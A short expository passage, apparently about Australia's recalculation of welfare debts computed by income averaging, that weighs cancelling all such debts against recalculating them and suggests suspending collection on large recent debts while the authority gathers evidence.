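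Cancelling every debt can also let some people keep money they owe. Beach notes that when Australian officials recalculated certain debts without averaging, some came out at least as high as the amount already collected. Recalculating every debt would identify these people, but it would take longer and might again require payslips that nobody has kept. Cancelling all the debts is usually better when they are small or old. For large recent debts, the authority can suspend collection and recalculate, provided it finds the missing evidence itself.
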